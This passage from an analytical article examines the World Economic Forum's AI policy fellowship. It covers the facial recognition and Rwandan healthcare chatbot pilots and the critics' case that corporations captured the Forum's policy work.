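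The revised version, the World Economic Forum's *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022), contains nine principles and a questionnaire. Under these principles, police should treat a match only as a lead, and a second examiner should check it before investigators receive it. Police should not search images gathered without a legal basis, or use the technology to infer someone's emotions, ethnicity or religion. Live facial recognition requires approval from an independent authority. In an emergency, senior officers can approve it but must inform the authority within 24 hours.

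Six agencies from Brazil, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden tested the draft in 2022. They had four months to complete the questionnaire and comment on the principles. All except the Brazilian police already used facial recognition. The pilot showed that training varied widely between agencies, that police found it hard to explain their use of the technology to the public, and that they needed more guidance on live use.

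The organisers did not ask whether the agencies complied with the principles, because they considered compliance outside the pilot's scope. Their claim that the framework works in practice therefore rests on the agencies' opinions of the text. Nobody measured whether the framework prevented mistaken arrests or changed how officers used the technology.

New Zealand Police, one of the six, has since adopted its own policy. It bans live facial recognition until the force understands the effects and has consulted communities, according to RNZ's *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy*. The ban is stricter than the Forum's rule on live use, and RNZ does not report that the pilot led to it.

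### Healthcare chatbots in Rwanda

The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020) is a guide to the responsible use of chatbots in healthcare. In Rwanda, the Forum's AI team and the local affiliate centre piloted it on a triage tool, which asks patients about their symptoms. The digital health companies Babylon and Babyl were partners, according to the Rwandan Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence Background*. The Forum's summary does not mention a fellow, so staff and the affiliate may have done the work alone.

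The developers adapted the tool to Rwanda's language, culture, patterns of disease and health system. The pilot's organisers used a series of questions and answers to record how the provider applied the principles, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework Rwanda Artificial Intelligence AI Triage Pilot*. They called the framework "soft governance", a way to adopt AI quickly while the law catches up. HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022) reports that they recommended the approach to other organisations that lacked clear regulations. But a provider's answers can show only that it considered the principles. To find out whether the chatbot directed patients to the right care, the organisers would have needed to compare its advice with clinicians' decisions.

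### Outputs and results

| Output | Year | Sending organisations | Pilot | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation white paper | 2020 | New Zealand government, Salesforce | Planned for New Zealand | Project ended in July 2021 with no commitments by New Zealand |
| Airport facial recognition framework | 2020 | French and Japanese governments, NEC | Narita airport completed the questionnaire | Revised principles; no reported certificates |
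| Police facial recognition framework | 2021, revised 2022 | French government | Six police agencies | Revised framework; compliance not measured |
| Healthcare chatbot framework | 2020 | None named in the Forum's summary | Triage tool in Rwanda | Published lessons, based on the provider's answers |

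## The charge of corporate influence and the replies to it

Salesforce, Deloitte and NEC lent staff to projects that produced guidance on buying, regulating or using AI, and all three companies sell AI products or services. Critics of the World Economic Forum have warned for years of corporate capture, in which public policy comes to serve the companies it should govern. They have written mainly about the Forum as a whole and its ties to the United Nations, so their arguments apply to the fellowship only as far as the facts about the centre support them.

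### The critics' case

Harris Gleckman, a sociologist and former head of the New York office of the UN's trade and development body, has made the fullest case. It starts with the Global Redesign Initiative, a Forum project of 2009–2010 on how to govern the world after the financial crisis. The Forum set up 40 expert councils and several industry bodies to write proposals, according to the Carnegie Council's *Multi-stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism* (2013). One result was a plan to partly replace decisions made by governments alone with multistakeholder governance, in which companies and other private bodies take part alongside governments. In *Multi-stakeholder Governance* (2016), Gleckman described the initiative as perhaps the clearest picture of the future that corporations and other elites want.

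Gleckman (2023), in *Multistakeholderism*, explained why companies might prefer this model to lobbying. Officials and campaigners can dismiss a company's direct appeal to government as self-interest. In a multistakeholder group, the company argues together with officials, scholars and civil society groups, whose presence makes its case look more legitimate. The same could happen in a fellowship. A clause protecting trade secrets would look self-serving in a software company's letter to a minister, but more neutral in a toolkit that a civil servant helped write.

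Unlike the conspiracy theories about the Forum, these criticisms rest on published agreements, accounts and author lists.

### Who can take part

Gleckman argues that the founders of a multistakeholder group, or the companies in it, choose the other participants, and that they tend to pick willing officials, industry-friendly civil society groups and cooperative scholars. The claim is about such groups in general, but it fits the centre's network. Private enterprises were a large majority of that network by January 2019, according to figures in Blackman's *World Economic Forum’s new Industry 4.0 policy bureau puts focus on AI* (2019).

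The fellowship drew on an even narrower range of groups. The World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* page describes more than 50 fellows across the network as coming "from government, business and academia", and does not mention civil society. Cost may be the reason, since a sending organisation probably had to pay someone's salary for up to a year while that person worked elsewhere. A ministry or a large software firm can afford that far more easily than a privacy charity or a group representing benefit claimants. Full partnership with the Forum was even harder to afford, as the top tier cost 600,000 Swiss francs a year in 2014.

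Organisations could also take part without lending staff. Civil society groups and Māori communities attended the New Zealand project's first workshop. In January 2019 the World Economic Forum announced that the UN's children's fund, human rights office and food programme had joined the network as its first international organisations. These participants could raise objections that a company might not. But someone who attends a workshop has less control over a text than someone who works on it for months, so the access claim is stronger against the fellowship than against the centre's public events.

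Governments do not necessarily do better when they run the process themselves. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*, a 2026 commentary on the government-hosted summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, finds that the hosts gradually gave researchers and civil society more chances to take part, but that these groups still had little power over agendas and results. It likens the summits to trade shows. Moving the centre's projects into ministries would therefore not have guaranteed a wider choice of participants.

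### Which problems the centre works on

Gleckman also objects that multistakeholder groups narrow the range of policies to those that can earn a commercial return. A commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New UN-World Economic Forum agreement gives multinationals influence* (2019) makes a similar complaint about the Forum's agreement with the UN, arguing that the agreement's fields of work are narrower than the goals governments had negotiated. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* describes the Forum's Global Future Councils, its expert advisory groups, as an effort to set global policy. None of these criticisms is specifically about the fellowship.

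The governments and companies that sent fellows influenced the centre's agenda, since a fellow's project usually followed the sender's interests. But the clearest examples, such as Denmark and New Zealand, are governments. It is harder to tell how much companies influenced the choice of projects, because the Forum does not appear to have published the proposals it turned down. Those proposals would show whether it avoided subjects its partners disliked.

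Companies could also benefit from how a project framed its question. The airport project was about how to use facial recognition responsibly, which takes some use of it for granted. The New Zealand white paper excluded competition policy and data protection, which may also have suited technology companies, though a small team might well have made the same choice without pressure from business.

The centre's purpose also inclined it towards adopting technology. According to the World Economic Forum, Klaus Schwab described the network in 2018 as a way to help governments and businesses adopt policies that would "maximize the benefits of science and technology for society". That aim was a poor fit for a government that wanted to discourage a technology. Still, both the procurement toolkit and the police framework advised against some uses, so the teams could evidently recommend restraint.

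### Who writes the text

According to Gleckman, corporate lobbying traditionally aimed to change what governments did, whereas most multistakeholder bodies now seek a direct role in governance. The Forum's own description of the fellowship supports part of this claim. The Forum credits fellows with "a key role in designing concepts and frameworks", and the procurement toolkit, the New Zealand white paper and the airport framework all had fellows from companies among their lead authors. The two sides can therefore agree on who wrote the texts while disagreeing about whether it matters.

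The main defence is that governments need technical knowledge. An official who has never bought a machine-learning system may not know what data it needs, how it fails or which tests a supplier can realistically run. Rules written without this knowledge could be impossible to follow or easy to evade. Fellows from companies also worked beside civil servants and academics who could challenge them. The Forum published the names and employers of its authors and contributors, whereas a private meeting between a lobbyist and a minister may leave no such record.

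This defence is a better argument for asking companies for advice than for making their employees lead authors. An engineer can explain how a model fails without drafting the clause on liability. Some company contributors, including Splunk's lead author, worked in government affairs or policy rather than engineering. People in these jobs often know the technology well, but they also represent their employers' interests to governments.

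Critics have proposed stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Gleckman points to global health, where treaties kept tobacco and infant formula companies out of official meetings about their products. A total ban would fit AI less well, because governments want to use the technology and companies hold much of the knowledge about it. A milder rule could let company fellows give evidence on every subject but bar them from drafting provisions that directly affect their employer's sales. The Forum doesn't appear to have published any such rule for the fellowship.

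The Forum does have some internal checks. According to its *Annual Report 2025–2026*, published in September 2026, an Engagement Leadership Team, a Technology Steering Group and similar internal bodies vet the suitability of partners and members and review project activities. These bodies could stop an unsuitable company from joining, but the Forum does not say that they check individual authors for conflicts of interest.

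### The preference for soft law

Gleckman also objects to the Forum's preference for voluntary rules. In a 2016 article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Gleckman identifies opt-in approaches to social and environmental problems as a central principle of the Global Redesign Initiative, and concludes that codes of conduct then become the norm in place of binding standards, except where binding standards protect trade and finance. Gleckman later added that companies can join a voluntary scheme when it looks profitable and leave whenever they wish.

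This criticism is about the Forum at large, but it also describes the centre's AI work, which consisted mainly of voluntary guidelines and questionnaires.

The Forum cannot legislate, so its drafts have to start as voluntary texts, whatever its partners prefer. Some could later become binding through a law or a contract, and the team behind the airport framework hoped for compulsory certification. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Forum opposed binding rules in principle.

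A voluntary framework would do more serious harm if it delayed or replaced a law. To show this, a critic would need to identify a government that dropped or delayed planned legislation because of the centre's work. None of the AI projects, including New Zealand's, provides a clear case.

### Work outside parliaments

The Transnational Institute, an international network of activist scholars based in Amsterdam, published a chapter that calls the Forum "a broker of corporate ideas and networks" and argues that open and accountable public authorities should govern across borders. Gleckman points out that if a joint project with a UN agency fails, the public sees the UN as failing in its mission, even though every other participant was free to leave. A ministry that pilots a Forum framework could take the blame in the same way.

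The reply is that governments remain free to ignore the fellows' work, and the New Zealand government largely did. A fellow's draft had no authority until officials adopted it. The British government changed its procurement guidelines before publishing them under its own name, and its ministers had to answer for them.

But officials can adopt a draft without much public debate. The British government reused some of the Forum's wording without a vote in parliament. Guidance that civil servants write alone can also escape public debate, so the fellowship did not create the problem, but it did make the early work harder to examine. Freedom of information laws generally cover public bodies but not private foundations, so a citizen might obtain a ministry's emails about a project but not the Forum's drafting files.

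Public consultation could have made up for some of this. New Zealand's project was supposed to include it but ended before it happened. The workshops were only a partial substitute, because the organisers chose whom to invite and participants had no vote on the final text.

### The dispute over the UN agreement

The largest organised protest was about the Forum's relations with the United Nations. On 13 June 2019 the two organisations signed an agreement to cooperate on finance, climate change, health, digital technology, gender equality and education. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, defended the agreement as "rooted in UN norms and values" and called the private sector's role in this work invaluable.

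That September, more than 200 civil society groups opposed the agreement (Common Dreams, 2019). Their open letter to Guterres eventually gained more than 400 signatories, according to the Transnational Institute. They called the agreement a form of corporate capture and feared that corporate leaders would become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments, with private access that other groups lacked. They also quoted the Global Redesign Initiative, which described intergovernmental agreements and institutions as "not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial" part of the international system. Instead of the partnership, they wanted public consultations with affected communities and rules against conflicts of interest throughout the UN.

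*The United Nations-World Economic Forum Strategic Partnership Framework for the 2030 Agenda* gives the Forum little formal power. It is not legally binding, each side pays its own costs, and neither intends to exchange confidential information. But these terms do not answer the complaint about access, because the agreement also provides for annual meetings between the two leaderships and an invitation for the secretary-general to give a keynote speech in Davos, opportunities that small organisations rarely get.

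The protests continued but did not end the partnership. According to Scoop's *148 groups worldwide urge UN to sever partnership with WEF* (2020), 148 organisations from 28 countries called for it to be revoked because they feared that companies would take over a UN summit on food. After the summit, CETIM's *Open Letter* said that the partnership still looked strong and that the event had served corporate interests.

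The dispute is only indirect evidence about the fellowship. Neither the agreement nor the 2019 letter mentions the centre or the lending of staff, though the agreement has a clause on standards for digital governance, a subject close to the centre's work. The letter's argument about privileged access applies to both the agreement and the fellowship, but its evidence comes from the UN.

### Company money and business leaders

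Companies provided most of the Forum's income while the fellowship was running. In the year to June 2021, partners and members paid 241 million Swiss francs, or 76% of the total, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025*. The share was unusually high because the Forum had no income from event fees that year. In the year to June 2025, partners and members paid 287 million francs, or 61% of a larger total. The revenue table has no line for the centre, so it does not show how much company money supported the fellows' work.

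The Forum had a record 973 partners in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), so it could probably manage without a company that disliked a particular framework. But it would find it much harder to take a position that most of its partners opposed. The funding is therefore better evidence of a general sympathy towards business than of control by any one firm.

Business leaders also hold many of the top positions. In 2026 the co-chairs of the board of trustees were Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chair of the drug company Roche. They became co-chairs in August 2025, years after fellows wrote the AI frameworks, so their appointment cannot explain the frameworks' content. On 4 December 2026 the Forum announced that the board had voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central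 Bank. Lagarde will start in the second half of March 2027, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). A former public official will then lead the board, but her appointment will not change who funds the Forum.

Marc Benioff has a closer connection to the fellowship. He runs Salesforce, which lent fellows to the centre's AI projects, and was already a trustee when the centre launched. There is no public evidence that Benioff or any other trustee intervened in a project. The board also includes people from outside business, such as the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, and the technology minister of Rwanda, which hosts an affiliate centre.

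### What would count as evidence of influence

A company and a government can want the same provision for different reasons, so a provision that suits a company does not prove that the company put it there. The best evidence of corporate influence would be a record showing that a company's fellow asked for a change, the team accepted it and a government then adopted it. No record this complete is public for any of the AI projects.

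Changes between drafts would be a good place to look for corporate influence. The police and airport teams both revised their principles after a trial. Readers can see what changed, but they would also need to know who requested each change. For example, the objections to a single AI regulator at the New Zealand project's San Francisco workshop would support the charge if they came mainly from companies. But officials from existing agencies would also have had reasons to resist a new regulator.

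Some provisions favour organisations that sent fellows. The procurement toolkit has some that help sellers and others that would cost them money, which is evidence against simple capture. The airport framework raises more doubts. NEC, Narita's supplier, lent one of the lead authors, and the proposed audit left out the algorithm, which spared NEC and its competitors a difficult test. The working group's explanation, that there was no agreed standard, was still reasonable.

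The same framework recommended certification, and another lead author worked for AFNOR Certification, which sells it. This is the clearest match between a recommendation and a contributor's business, although the author was apparently not a fellow. AFNOR's expertise was also an obvious reason to involve it. An independent comparison with other oversight, such as inspections by a public regulator, would have made the recommendation more convincing.

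Career moves are the least documented kind of evidence, and no public study seems to have followed the fellows' later careers. A fellow normally returned to the sending organisation, so a return to Salesforce or a ministry would mean little. An official's move from government to a company that had worked on the same project would be stronger evidence of corporate influence, especially if the company then sold to the official's old department. In their own publications, the fellows wrote more about the frameworks than about how the teams settled disagreements.

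Many regulators publish the responses to their consultations under each respondent's name. The Forum could do the same with comments on its old drafts, and outsiders could then check which companies asked for changes and whether they got them.
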